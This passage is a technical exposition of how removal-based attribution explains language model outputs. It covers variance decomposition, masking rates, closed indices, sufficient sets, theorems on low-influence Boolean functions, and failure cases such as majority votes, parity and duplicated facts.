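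Fumagalli and colleagues prove that marginal and conditional removal agree when the inputs are independent. Baseline removal also agrees with them if the baseline is the average input and the function is multilinear, meaning that it can multiply different inputs together but its output follows a straight line as any single input changes. Outside such cases, the choice of baseline can matter a lot, and no baseline is completely neutral. In another of their experiments, a model that rates film reviews from −1 to 1 gave 0.54 when the whole review was removed, so every effect in that analysis is a change from a mildly positive score.

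### How often parts are removed

The experimenter also has to decide how often to remove each part. All the shares in the previous section assumed a fair coin toss. Let p be the probability of keeping each sentence, and write each mask entry as m = p + d, where d is its deviation from the average and has variance p(1 − p). For the AND prompt,

v = m₁m₂ = p² + p·d₁ + p·d₂ + d₁d₂

The middle two terms are the main effects, each with variance p² × p(1 − p). The last term is the interaction, with variance [p(1 − p)]². The interaction's share of the total variance is therefore (1 − p)/(1 + p). For the OR prompt, v = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂). The calculation is the same with p and 1 − p exchanged, so the interaction share is p/(2 − p).

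At p = 0.5, the interaction accounts for 1/3 of the variance in both prompts. At p = 0.9, it accounts for 5% in the AND prompt and 82% in the OR prompt. The shares differ because the main effects have a combined variance of 0.1458 for AND and 0.0018 for OR, while the interaction's variance is 0.0081 in both. With the other sentence nearly always present, removing one usually loses the answer in the AND prompt and usually changes nothing in the OR prompt. The 82% is a share of very little variation, since the model loses the answer in the OR prompt for only 1% of masks.

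The same calculation works for the lamp prompt, where the answer depends on whether the number of switch presses is odd:

| Chance of keeping each part | Interaction share, AND | Interaction share, OR | Interaction share, lamp with 5 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 5% | 66% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| 90% | 5% | 82% | 66% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 98% | 8% |

For the lamp, the best additive explanation accounts for none of the variance at a keeping rate of 50% and for 92% of it at a rate of 99%. The model is the same at both rates, but at 99% the masks rarely remove more than one press, and removing one press always turns the lamp off. The additive explanation still fails when a mask removes two presses, but such masks are too rare to lower its R² much.

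The masking rate p also connects variance-based analysis to simpler scores. As p approaches 1, a part's average effect approaches its leave-one-out score, and as p approaches 0, it approaches the effect of adding the part to an empty prompt. Some methods weight the masks, which in effect raises the rate. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) explains that LIME, a widely used method that fits an additive explanation to random masks, gives more weight to masks close to the original prompt. Two values of R² are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same masking rate and weights.

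### Sentences that always occur together

So far, each sentence has been kept or removed by its own coin toss. Now suppose an analyst has only existing documents, in which two sentences always occur together. The only available masks are then (1,1), with both sentences present, and (0,0), with both absent. A model that needs both sentences, a model that needs either one and a model that uses only the first all behave identically on these masks, so the analyst can't use the data to divide the variance between the two sentences.

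Weaker dependence is less of an obstacle. In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) prove that their version of the decomposition is unique under two conditions. Roughly, no group of inputs may completely determine another, and none may come arbitrarily close to doing so. Two sentences that always occur together violate the first condition. Even when both conditions hold, some effects can be correlated, so their variances may not add up to the total.

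Another approach divides the full variance among the inputs. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, recommend doing this with Shapley effects, which are never negative. If two inputs determine each other, both receive the same credit. An input that the function ignores can also receive credit. If f = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the unused x₂ receives 0.9²/2, or about 40% of the variance.

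Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, consider this undesirable and propose a rule that gives such an input no credit. Both rules are conventions for sharing credit, and neither can show which of two inseparable sentences a model uses, because the data don't contain that information.

With a language model, the experimenter can usually avoid the problem by creating the missing cases. Tossing a separate coin to decide whether to keep each sentence produces all four masks, even if real documents contain only two, and the decomposition is unique again. But many of the resulting prompts are unlike anything the model would normally receive. A pronoun may lose the name it refers to, or a table may lose its heading. As Delaunay notes, models can behave erratically on such inputs, and the attribution will then partly describe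 that behaviour.

Long prompts make this worse. If a fair coin decides whether to keep each of 1,000 sentences, more than 99% of masks keep between 450 and 550. The experiment then measures how the model responds to documents missing about half their text, and almost never to anything close to the original. Keeping more of the sentences makes the prompts more natural, but it also changes the interaction shares, as the table above shows.

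### Removing content or replacing it

An experimenter can replace part of the input with different content instead of deleting it. Deleting the April sentence tests whether the model needs it, since the model then has no figure for April and may say so. Changing the sentence to "The April invoice came to 310 euros" tests whether the answer follows what the sentence says, in which case the model will probably answer "310 euros".

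Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared the two methods on the internal components of language models, so their results don't directly measure the effect of removing sentences but do show how far the methods can disagree. The researchers divided GPT-2 small, an early language model, into 24 components and had it complete factual statements such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". They either set each component's output to zero or replaced it with the same component's output on another prompt, then measured the resulting change with a formula modelled on the total index.

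A component in the model's first layer ranked first when components were scored by replacing their outputs with those from another prompt, but 9th, 11th and 13th on three standard importance scores, one of them based on setting outputs to zero. In the Yahoo example, inserting the component's output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from 1st to 95th place among the model's predictions. Across the factual prompts, replacing this component's output changed the score 2.31 times as much as setting it to zero.

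The result depended on the task. When the model had to work out which of two people received something, setting the same component to zero did more damage than replacing its output. To check whether the gap came from zero being an unusual value, Guo and colleagues used the component's average output instead, which reduced the gap from 0.103 to 0.067. The experiments cover two small models and single-token answers. In the other model, the most important component for factual statements was again in the first layer but was of a different type.

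This distinction also affects the financial-advisor experiment by Pawar and colleagues, who swapped details to test necessity but blanked them out to test sufficiency. The low correlation between the two rankings may therefore be partly due to the change of method rather than a real difference between necessity and sufficiency.

### Choosing the input parts

The remaining choice is how to divide the input. Single tokens give the finest detail, but they often mean little by themselves. Delaunay points out that the models under test split a blood pressure reading such as "68/40" into several tokens, and half a reading is not useful to a model. Whole sentences are easier to interpret and there are fewer of them, but the prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* still have between 32,768 and 16,777,216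 possible masks.

How the prompt is divided also determines what counts as an interaction. If an experimenter removes the two sentences of the AND prompt together as one part, the interaction disappears. That part has a first-order index of 1, and an additive explanation is perfect. Splitting a sentence into words can create an interaction. "The April invoice came to 260 euros" may be useful only if both "April" and "260" remain, so the sentence's main effect becomes an interaction between words. A mean dimension therefore describes a model's output only for a particular way of dividing the prompt.

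Merging parts of the input helps with some of the problems above. If two sentences always occur together, they can be treated as one part, and there is no need to divide the credit between them. If a document states the same fact twice, removing the whole document removes both copies, so leave-one-out no longer gives the fact a score of zero. Copies in other documents still cause the same problem.

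*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people group words into parts themselves. Participants in the study found the resulting explanations more useful than those from two automatic methods, but this doesn't show that the explanations were accurate. Larger parts make an explanation less specific. If the whole prompt is a single part, that part receives all the credit and there are no interactions, but the explanation doesn't show where in the prompt the answer came from.

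## When is a small part of the input enough to explain the output?

Once an experimenter has chosen a score, a removal method, a masking rate and a way of dividing the prompt, whether a few sentences explain the output is a definite mathematical question, which we can answer by computing the closed index. As before, each part stays with probability 1/2, independently of the others, unless the text gives another rate.

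### The closed-index criterion

Let A be a set of input parts. A few-input explanation based on A may predict v with any function g of the mask entries in A. The best choice is again the conditional average E[v | A]. To see why, split the error of g in two:

mean of (v − g)² = mean of (v − E[v | A])² + mean of (E[v | A] − g)²

The cross term is zero because, when the state of the parts in A is fixed, the second difference is constant and the first averages to zero. Choosing g = E[v | A] makes the last term zero, and the other term does not depend on g. As O'Donnell notes, E[v | A] is also the sum of all the effects inside A, since averaging over the remaining parts removes every effect that involves any of them. The R² of E[v | A] is therefore the closed index of A.

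There is an explanation that uses k parts of the input and has an R² of at least 1 − ε if and only if some set of k parts has a closed index of at least 1 − ε.

Checking a particular set doesn't require computing any effects. Draw one mask, then draw a second that agrees with it on A and tosses new coins for all other parts. An identity in Hoyt and Owen implies that the correlation between the two values of v is the closed index of A. If v is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the two values differ with probability

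2 Var(v) × (1 − closed index of A)

Suppose a model gives its original answer for half of all masks, so Var(v) = ¼. If A has a closed index of 0.95, redrawing everything outside A changes the outcome only 2.5% of the time.

Total indices narrow the search for A. Leaving out a part loses every effect that involves it, so any part with a total index above ε must belong to every set that reaches 1 − ε. Leaving out a group of parts loses at most the sum of their total indices. The search is difficult when many parts each have a small total index. In the complaint-counting prompt, each of the 1,000 letters has a total index of 0.001, so no particular letter is indispensable at ε = 0.1, but any set that reaches 0.9 must contain at least 900 letters.

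### Two good explanations must overlap

Two analysts might find different small sets, A and B, that both reach a closed index of 1 − ε. If the mask entries are independent, the sets can't differ by much, because the part they share must have a closed index of at least 1 − 2ε.

The proof uses only the fact that the shares of all effects sum to 1. Effects that don't lie wholly inside A have a combined share of at most ε, and so do effects that don't lie wholly inside B. An effect that doesn't lie wholly inside the overlap involves a part missing from A or from B, so it belongs to at least one of these two groups. Such effects therefore have a combined share of at most 2ε, which leaves at least 1 − 2ε for effects inside the overlap.

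The bound is exact in some cases. Suppose three sentences have only main effects, with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The first and second sentences together reach 0.9, and so do the first and third. The two pairs share only the first sentence, which reaches 0.8 on its own.

If the parts of the input are independent, two sets with no part in common can't both have closed indices above ½, since the closed index of the empty set is 0. This holds even for redundant sentences. In the OR prompt, where either of two sentences gives the answer, each sentence alone has a closed index of only 1/3. The result fails without independence, because two sentences that always occur together predict v equally well, and both can reach an R² of 1 despite having no part in common.

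### Outputs that are yes or no

The complaint-counting prompt has the lowest possible mean dimension, but a few inputs can't explain its output. When the output has only two possible values, low interaction is much stronger evidence that a few inputs explain it. The relevant measure is total influence, the average number of parts whose state, if changed alone, would change the output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) calls this average sensitivity and finds that transformers, the networks behind most language models, tend to have less of it than an older type of network. For a yes/no output, total influence equals 4 Var(v) times the mean dimension, so it is never larger than the mean dimension.

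Ehud Friedgut proved in 1998 that a yes/no function with low total influence is close to a function of few inputs. In O'Donnell's version, if the total influence is I, some function of at most exp(C × I/ε) parts of the prompt, for a constant C, matches the output on all but a fraction ε of masks. The length of the prompt does not appear in the bound.

The proof keeps the parts whose influence is at least τ. Influences sum to I, so there are at most I/τ of these parts. Changing any other part alters the output on only a tiny fraction of masks. When a yes/no output changes that rarely, nearly all the variance involving the part must come from interactions among many parts. Large interactions can't hold much variance in total, because total influence counts an interaction's variance once for each part in it. The parts with little influence therefore have little effect on the output, even when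 taken together.

O'Donnell also gives a bound without unknown constants:

number of parts ≤ (I³/ε²) × 9^(I/ε)

The AND prompt has a total influence of 1 because each of its two sentences changes the outcome half the time, when the other is present. At an error rate of 10%, the bound is 100 × 9¹⁰, or about 350 billion parts, although two are enough. At 25%, the bound is still 104,976 parts, even though always predicting "no answer", whatever the prompt, would have the same error rate. The theorem shows what kind of output a few inputs can explain, but its bound is not useful for real prompts.

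O'Donnell notes that the exponential growth is necessary, so a better proof could not remove it. Suppose an archive has 1,024 files of ten sentences each, and the model answers "yes" if at least one file is complete. The total influence is about 7.4, so for a typical mask only a few of the 10,240 sentences could each change the answer alone. Yet a set needs more than 9,500 sentences to reach a closed index of 0.9, because any file outside it might be the complete one. Given the exponential growth, *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* (Kelman, Kindler and colleagues, 2019) describes Friedgut's theorem as useless once total influence grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs.

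*Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler* (Eldan, Kindler and colleagues, 2022) later weakened the assumption. It shows that one can raise each mask's sensitivity to a power between ½ and 1 before averaging, so occasional masks with very high sensitivity count for less.

### When almost everything is a main effect

A stronger conclusion holds if a yes/no output has almost no interactions. The simplest case is an output with none at all, where adding a given part changes v by the same amount whatever else is present. Since v is always 0 or 1, that amount must be 0, 1 or −1. If two parts each changed v by 1 or −1, v would take three different values. So at most one part has any effect, and v is either 1 only when that part is present, 1 only when it is absent, or constant.

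The Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem extends this to outputs where interactions account for a small share δ of the variance. Either one part nearly decides such an output or the output is nearly constant. For outputs that are "yes" on half of all masks, O'Donnell gives the error rate of a rule based on one part as δ/4 plus a correction that shrinks faster than δ. Ignoring the correction, an additive R² of 0.99 means that the rule is wrong on about 0.25% of masks.

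Suppose the output, written as +1 or −1, is close to a sum of main effects a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ. Minzer (2021), in *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021*, begins the proof by squaring this sum. The square of the output is always 1, so the square of the sum should be nearly constant. But it contains a term 2aᵢaⱼsᵢsⱼ for every pair of parts, and these terms vary from mask to mask. They can all be small only if one coefficient is much larger than the rest.

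If an additive explanation of a yes/no output has an R² close to 1, and the output does vary, then one sentence accounts for nearly all of the variation. An explanation that gives ten sentences equal credit therefore can't have an R² close to 1.

The masking rate matters here too. *Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem for slices of the Boolean cube* (Filmus, 2014) proves that when masks keep nearly all parts or nearly none, the conclusion weakens from one input to a small number of inputs. In the AND prompt, for example, if masks keep each sentence 99% of the time, interactions account for only 0.5% of the variance, but neither sentence alone decides the output. The model loses its answer on only 2% of masks, and a rule based on the first sentence alone misses half of those cases, even though it is wrong on only about 1% of all masks.

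### Why graded outputs are different

Both theorems rely on the output having only two values. A part with little influence on a yes/no output rarely changes it, but any change reverses the outcome. If the output is graded, a part with little influence may instead change it slightly every time. Many such parts can add up to a large effect without interacting, as the letters of complaint do.

*On the Fourier tails of bounded functions over the discrete cube* (Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues, 2006) gives the same example in standard form, as the sum of n inputs, each +1 or −1, divided by √n. Its variance is 1 for any n and consists entirely of main effects, but no function of only a few inputs comes close to it. A log-probability can behave this way if many sentences each supply a little evidence for the response. A low mean dimension then supports an additive explanation, but finding out whether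 a few inputs are also enough to explain the output requires calculating closed indices.

Probabilities are also graded, but they can't go below 0 or above 1, which rules out some of these cases. Dinur and colleagues prove that a bounded function is close to a function of few inputs if interactions among more than k inputs account for a share of the variance no larger than the order of exp(−k² log k). For yes/no functions, an earlier theorem by Jean Bourgain requires only that this share be below roughly 1/√k. At k = 5, leaving out constants, the limits are about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for bounded functions and 0.45 for yes/no functions. No experiment on a language model could measure a share as small as 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. An analyst could apply a cutoff to turn the probability into a yes or no, but the theorems would then describe that yes/no output instead of the probability.

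### Sufficient sets for a single case

A set that meets the closed-index criterion predicts the output across nearly all masks. People often want to know only what was enough to produce the output in one case. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) defines this for yes/no outputs. A set is sufficient at level δ if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when the parts in the set keep their states from that case and coin tosses decide the others.

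A few-input explanation gives a sufficient set in most cases. If a set of parts A has a closed index of 0.95, redrawing the other parts changes a yes/no output at most 2.5% of the time on average, so it can change the output more than 10% of the time in at most a quarter of cases. The full prompt may be one of these exceptions, since it is only one of 2ⁿ masks. Suppose a model answers whenever the first of 21 sentences is present, except that it refuses when all 21 are present. The first sentence alone predicts the outcome for every one of the 2,097,152 masks except the full prompt. The refusal is reliable only if all 21 sentences are kept.

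An output can also have several sufficient sets, and these need not overlap. In the full OR prompt, each of the two sentences is sufficient by itself. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example where the sets do overlap, a function that checks whether a string contains three zeros in a row. In the string 01000010, the third to fifth digits are sufficient, and so are the fourth to sixth. Someone who reports "the" sufficient set may therefore have picked one of several. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that certain kinds of explanations that cover all inputs are unique.

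The difference between explaining one case and explaining all of them is largest when some inputs determine which other input matters. Suppose ten lines of a prompt each give one binary digit of a number from 0 to 1,023, and another 1,024 lines each state whether a different invoice has been paid. The model reports whether the invoice with that number has been paid. Here a coin toss for each line sets the digit to 0 or 1, or the invoice to "paid" or "unpaid", instead of keeping or removing the line, but the mathematics is the same.

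In every case, 11 lines are sufficient: the ten digits and the invoice they select. The other 1,023 lines can change freely without affecting the answer. But no set of 11 lines explains the output across cases, because each case may select a different invoice:

| Lines in the set | Number of lines | Closed index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 0 |
| 10 digits and 1 invoice | 11 | 0.001 |
| all invoices | 1,024 | 0.001 |
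| 9 digits and all invoices | 1,033 | 0.5 |
| 10 digits and 512 invoices | 522 | 0.5 |
| 10 digits and 922 invoices | 932 | 0.9 |

If the set includes all ten digits, the closed index equals the fraction of invoices in the set. If a digit is missing, two invoices are equally likely, so the index can't exceed 0.5 even if the set contains every invoice. An R² of 0.9 therefore requires at least 932 of the 1,034 lines. The 11 lines that determine the answer in any one case do not explain the model's behaviour over all cases.

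The output can depend on exponentially more parts overall than a sufficient set contains. If the parts are set by fair coin tosses, the number needed to approximate the output can't be much larger than that. O'Donnell proves that if every "yes" has a sufficient set of at most w parts, a function that depends on only (1/ε)^(Cw) parts, for a constant C, matches the output on all but a fraction ε of cases. The invoice example comes close to this limit, since its sufficient sets have 11 lines and its output depends on about 2¹⁰ lines overall.

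Even this limit disappears if masks rarely keep each part. Suppose any one of 1,000 documents is enough for the model to answer, and masks keep each document with probability 1/1,000. The model then answers for 63% of masks. Each time it answers, a single document is sufficient, but no small fixed set of documents is enough to predict when it will answer. *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* (2026) proves a conjecture by Friedgut about functions like this one, in which adding parts never turns a "yes" into a "no". If such a function has low sensitivity on a suitable scale, it is close to a function whose "yes" outputs all have small sufficient sets.

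### How hard it is to find them

An obvious way to find a sufficient set is to start with the full prompt and remove parts one at a time, as long as the rest is still sufficient. The result can depend heavily on the order of removal. If one sentence states the answer and nine others together imply it, removing the one sentence first means that all nine others have to stay, even though the one sentence would have been sufficient alone.

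If a small error rate is allowed, adding a part to a sufficient set can make it insufficient, whereas adding a part to A never lowers its closed index. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 90% of cases overall but in only 80% of cases where a certain sentence is present. In a case where the sentence is present and the answer is "yes", the empty set is sufficient at the 90% level, but the set containing only that sentence is not. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports a result by Arenas and colleagues that, for decision trees, one can quickly find a set from which no part can be removed if the set must guarantee the output, but the problem becomes NP-hard if the set only has to make the output probable.

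Wäldchen and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is hard in general. There are many sets to consider (a prompt of 1,000 sentences has 166 million sets of three), and checking even one exactly means counting the outcomes over all states of the other parts. Sampling mostly solves the checking problem if borderline cases don't matter, but the search remains hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of inputs and α is any positive number. For d = 1,000 and α = 0.1, that factor is about 500, so if the smallest set had two sentences, an algorithm with this guarantee could still return all 1,000.

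These are worst-case results about arbitrary logical circuits, which neural networks can simulate. They don't show that ordinary prompts are hard to analyse, and an analyst who only cares about sets of one or two sentences can try them all.

Interactions between inputs cause much of the difficulty. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study networks whose score is a sum of components, each of which depends on only some of the inputs. They count a set of inputs as sufficient if fixing those inputs keeps the decision the same for every permitted value of the others. If each component depends on a single input, the largest drops that the inputs can cause in the score add up. Suppose the score is 5 above the threshold, and five inputs could lower it by at most 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0.5. The three inputs with the smallest effects can lower it by 3.5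 together, but letting a fourth vary could lower it by at least 5.5, which would change the decision. The smallest sufficient set therefore has two inputs.

When components share inputs, adding up their worst drops can overstate how far the total falls. In one of the paper's examples, changing an input lowers one component from 3 to −2 and raises another from −2 to 3. The total stays at 1, although the worst drops add up to 5. Refaeli and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, finding the smallest set is then as hard as it is for general networks, even if every interaction involves only a small fixed number of inputs. The problem becomes manageable again when the interactions are sparse and overlap little.

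*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) avoids the hardness results by proving a weaker guarantee. Its algorithm has to succeed only for most random cases, and the benchmark for the size of its set is the average size of the smallest sufficient sets across cases, not the size of the smallest set for the case at hand. The guaranteed size does not grow with the number of inputs, and the running time grows only polynomially.

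The algorithm builds the set one part at a time. At each step it adds the part that, once fixed, most reduces the output's sensitivity to noise. This sensitivity is the chance that the output changes when each remaining part has a small probability of being redrawn. The algorithm then fixes the added part at its state in the case and repeats. This amounts to following one path through a decision tree without building the tree. For the invoices, a tree could test the ten digits and then the selected invoice. The whole tree contains 2,047 tests, but any one case passes through only 11.

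Measuring sensitivity to noise also helps identify the relevant inputs when the output is a parity. Anchors, an earlier method, adds whichever part most increases the probability that the output stays the same. If the output is the parity of two inputs, fixing one of them leaves that probability at ½, so Anchors can't distinguish the two relevant inputs from the others and may add every irrelevant input first. With a 10% chance of redrawing each input, fixing one of the relevant inputs lowers the sensitivity to noise from 9.5% to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it at 9.5%.

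The guarantee is still weak in practice. If the smallest set averages two parts, and the error rate and the fraction of failed cases may each be 10%, the bound in the proof is above 10⁵⁸ parts, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes that fair coin tosses generate the cases. Someone asking about a particular response wants an explanation for the full prompt, and a guarantee for most random masks need not hold for that prompt.

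## Which behaviours mislead every short explanation?

Some outputs cannot be explained by any small set of inputs. This can happen when many inputs each matter a little, when many inputs interact, or when the input contains copies of the same information. Some kinds of short explanation still work in each case, but for a plain majority vote, explanations with few inputs, additive explanations and explanations with few interactions all fail. In this section, an explanation fails if its R² is below 0.9 when a fair coin toss sets the state of each part of the input.

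### Many weak inputs

If n inputs contribute equally to a sum, as the letters of complaint do, any k of them have a closed index of k/n. A few inputs or effects then can't explain the behaviour, and only the additive explanation works.

When the contributions are unequal, each input's share is proportional to the square of its weight, so one strong input can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose one sentence adds 10 to the score of an answer and eleven others add 1 each. The strong sentence has a share of 100/111, or 90%, and a few-input explanation that names it alone passes the test. Yet deleting the other eleven lowers the score by 11, while deleting the strong sentence lowers it by only 10. The test misses this because random masks nearly always keep some of the weak sentences and remove others, so their combined contribution stays close to its average. A high R² for one sentence therefore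 doesn't mean that the rest of the prompt can be deleted with little effect.

### Majority votes

Suppose a prompt contains 1,001 product reviews and the model reports whether most of them are positive. As in the invoice-number example, a coin toss decides what each part says rather than whether it is kept or removed. Here, it makes each review positive or negative.

The closed index of a fraction α of the reviews is the correlation between the outcomes of two draws that agree on that fraction. The two counts of positive reviews have a correlation of α, and with this many reviews they are close to normally distributed. The outcome depends only on whether the count is above or below the halfway mark, and for normal variables that reduces the correlation to

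closed index = (2/π) × arcsin(α)

with the arcsine in radians. O'Donnell gives the same limit for an election in which the count garbles each vote with a fixed probability.

| Fraction of inputs known | Equal sum | Majority | Parity of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0 |

The figure for half the reviews is one third because, after someone has read half of them, the probability that positive reviews will win is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A variable spread evenly over that range has a variance of 1/12, and the outcome has a variance of 1/4, so the ratio is 1/3. To reach 0.9, a few-input explanation must include about 989 of the 1,001 reviews.

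Additive explanations do better but still fail. O'Donnell shows that the main effects' share of the variance in a majority vote approaches 2/π, or about 64%, as the number of voters grows. No other rule that answers "yes" half the time and gives every input the same main effect has a noticeably larger share.

Interactions between reviews account for the remaining 36% of the variance, and there are far too many to list. A random set that includes each review with probability α contains all the members of a k-review interaction with probability αᵏ, so the coefficient of αᵏ in the expansion of the arcsine formula is the share of variance from k-review interactions. Three-review interactions account for 10.6% of the variance, divided equally among 166,666,500 sets of three. Including all of them raises R² only from 0.64 to 0.74, and reaching 0.9 requires interactions among as many as 25 reviews.

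The vote can be described in one short sentence, "the model checks whether more than half the reviews are positive", but that sentence is not a list of inputs, scores or effects. An additive explanation can also work if the analyst scores the model's log-odds instead of its yes/no answer. If the log-odds rise by the same amount with each positive review, they are a sum of equal contributions, and the interactions come only from the yes/no cutoff. An explanation that names only a few inputs fails for both the log-odds and the yes/no answer.

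Looking at a single case can make the vote seem simpler than it is. Guaranteeing a positive result requires fixing 501 positive reviews, but fixing just 40 keeps the result positive 90% of the time when coin tosses decide the other 961. Those 40 reviews are therefore a sufficient set at the 90% level, although their closed index is below 0.03. Any other 40 positive reviews would do the same.

*Noise stability of functions with low influences* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz, 2008) proves that majority is close to the easiest to explain from a random subset among yes/no outputs that are balanced between the two answers and in which no single input has much influence. For any such output, a random fraction α of the inputs explains, on average, at most (2/π) × arcsin(α) of the variance, plus an error that vanishes as the largest influence shrinks. The paper also proves that revealing a random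 fraction of the inputs almost always leaves the outcome at least slightly undecided. Both results concern random sets, so a well-chosen set can do better. For example, if the model ignores half the reviews, the other half explains everything.

When an output depends on whether a weighted sum passes a cutoff, the weights can misrepresent how much each input matters. O'Donnell describes the board of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and needed more than 58 to pass a motion. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass one. The other three could never change the result, since even 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 is only 56. An explanation of the board's decisions that listed the weights would assign the fourth member a weight of 21 out of 115, even though that member had no effect.

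### Parity over all inputs

No explanation that cites only a few inputs works for the log of 1,000 switch presses, because the lamp's final state is the parity of all the entries. Knowing 999 entries is no better than knowing none, since the lamp could still be on or off depending on the remaining entry.

Parity is harder to detect than a majority vote. An analyst who used random masks to test every set of up to ten entries would find no effect, and might reasonably conclude that the output was noise. But leave-one-out would show that every entry matters in the full prompt.

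*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can't compute parity for inputs of every length, and that two layers are the minimum. The proof uses average sensitivity, another name for total influence, which is n for parity but grows no faster than √n times a power of log n for any one-layer transformer. A majority vote has an average sensitivity of about √n, and one layer can compute it by averaging its inputs. Majority, the function on which all three kinds of explanation fail, is therefore easier for a transformer to compute than parity.

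A model that can represent parity may not learn it. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that transformers have repeatedly struggled to learn the parity of whole strings. In the group's own experiments, transformers learned functions of a few bits almost perfectly, even when 10% of the training labels were wrong. These results make models seem unlikely to learn parity over an entire prompt, but they don't make majority votes seem unlikely. The group divides sensitivity by input length, which gives 1 for parity but only 0.025 for a majority vote among 1,001 inputs. A model can therefore have very low sensitivity on this scale and still depend on nearly everything in its prompt.

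Most functions, unlike parity and majority, have no simple rule. Suppose we toss a coin to choose a yes or no output for each of the 1,048,576 states of 20 binary inputs. Leaving out any one input then lowers the closed index to about one half. The main effects together account for about 0.002% of the variance, and reaching an R² of 0.9 takes hundreds of thousands of effects. Nearly all yes/no functions of 20 inputs behave like this, so a short explanation of a model works only when the model computes an unusually simple function.

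### Copies of the same fact

The OR prompt has two copies of an invoice total. With r copies, the model gives its answer unless a mask removes all of them:

v = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) … (1 − mᵣ)

If each copy stays with probability ½, all 2ʳ − 1 effects have the same share of the variance. A set of k copies therefore explains (2ᵏ − 1)/(2ʳ − 1) of the variance (its closed index), and the best additive explanation has an R² of r/(2ʳ − 1). With four copies, one copy explains 1/15 of the variance, three explain 7/15, and all four explain all of it. The best additive explanation reaches 4/15.

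Copies are easy to explain once all of them are found, but missing even one makes a good explanation nearly impossible. Even with ten copies, naming nine explains slightly less than half the variance. The list of effects is long only because each effect is a product, as it was for parity. A single OR effect, which switches on when any copy is present, describes the output completely.

When a prompt contains several copies of the same information, each copy is sufficient and none is necessary, so a removal experiment gives no reason to name one rather than another. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, illustrate this with a person asking the way to a café. One passer-by says to walk two blocks and turn left, a second repeats the advice, and a third gives different directions. They argue that an explanation of the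 left turn should mainly credit the first passer-by and give the second almost no credit, since the second adds no information.

The paper's scoring method measures how much information each piece of context provides about the output when all the rest is known. If two passers-by both say to turn left, neither adds anything once the other is known, so both score zero. The paper proves this for duplicates. It also claims that adding redundant context leaves the existing scores unchanged, which can't be right in general, because adding a duplicate can lower the original's score to zero. Zeros for both passers-by are correct if the scores measure necessity, but a reader could easily conclude that the advice had no effect. To credit only the first passer-by, a method would need an extra rule, such as preferring whichever copy comes first, and that rule wouldn't show which one the listener relied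 on.

Which copies a benchmark accepts also affects how systems rank. Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 published systems that answer questions about documents and cite passages as evidence. The original benchmark accepts only the passages annotators marked, while the new scores also credit copies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th place to 19th, and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters rose from 20th to 4th. Systems that cited about five passages per question lost ground to systems that cited fewer than two. Unmarked copies were especially common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had one, compared with 4% of questions about tutorial slides.

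Treating all the copies as one part avoids the choice, if the experimenter can find them. Yuan and colleagues searched for copies automatically and masked every one they found. Across three models, this closed 78% of the gap between masking one region and masking every copy the annotators had identified. Some copies may lie outside the prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol kept a third of its correct answers even when the masked region held the prompt's only copy of the key figure or phrase. The model may have guessed or worked out some of those answers, but it may also have learned some facts in training, which masking the prompt can't remove.

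### Products and groups

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies how badly additive scores fit products of inputs. A product is 1 when all its inputs are present and 0 otherwise, like the answer to the AND prompt. Additive scores fit it badly because the inputs interact. The paper describes the inputs as correlated, but the problem arises even if their values are statistically independent.

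You et al. measure two kinds of error in explanations that score each input. For the insertion error, they start with no inputs, add a set of them, and compare the rise in the output with the sum of the set's scores. For the deletion error, they start with every input, remove a set, and compare the fall with the sum. They then add up the absolute errors over all possible sets.

When the output is a single product of d inputs, insertion is easy. If every input scores zero, the only error comes from inserting all d inputs at once, so the total error is 1. Deletion is harder because removing any input lowers the output from 1 to 0. To avoid error, the scores in every non-empty set would have to sum to 1, which is impossible for two or more inputs. Insertion also becomes hard when the output is the sum of two products that each contain two thirds of the inputs and have one third in common.

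For both hard cases, You et al. prove that the total error can't fall below the solution of an optimization problem. They solved this problem by computer for up to 20 inputs and fitted exponential curves to the results. The fitted total grows about 1.22-fold with each added input for insertion and 1.94-fold for deletion. They conjecture that the exponential growth continues beyond 20 inputs.

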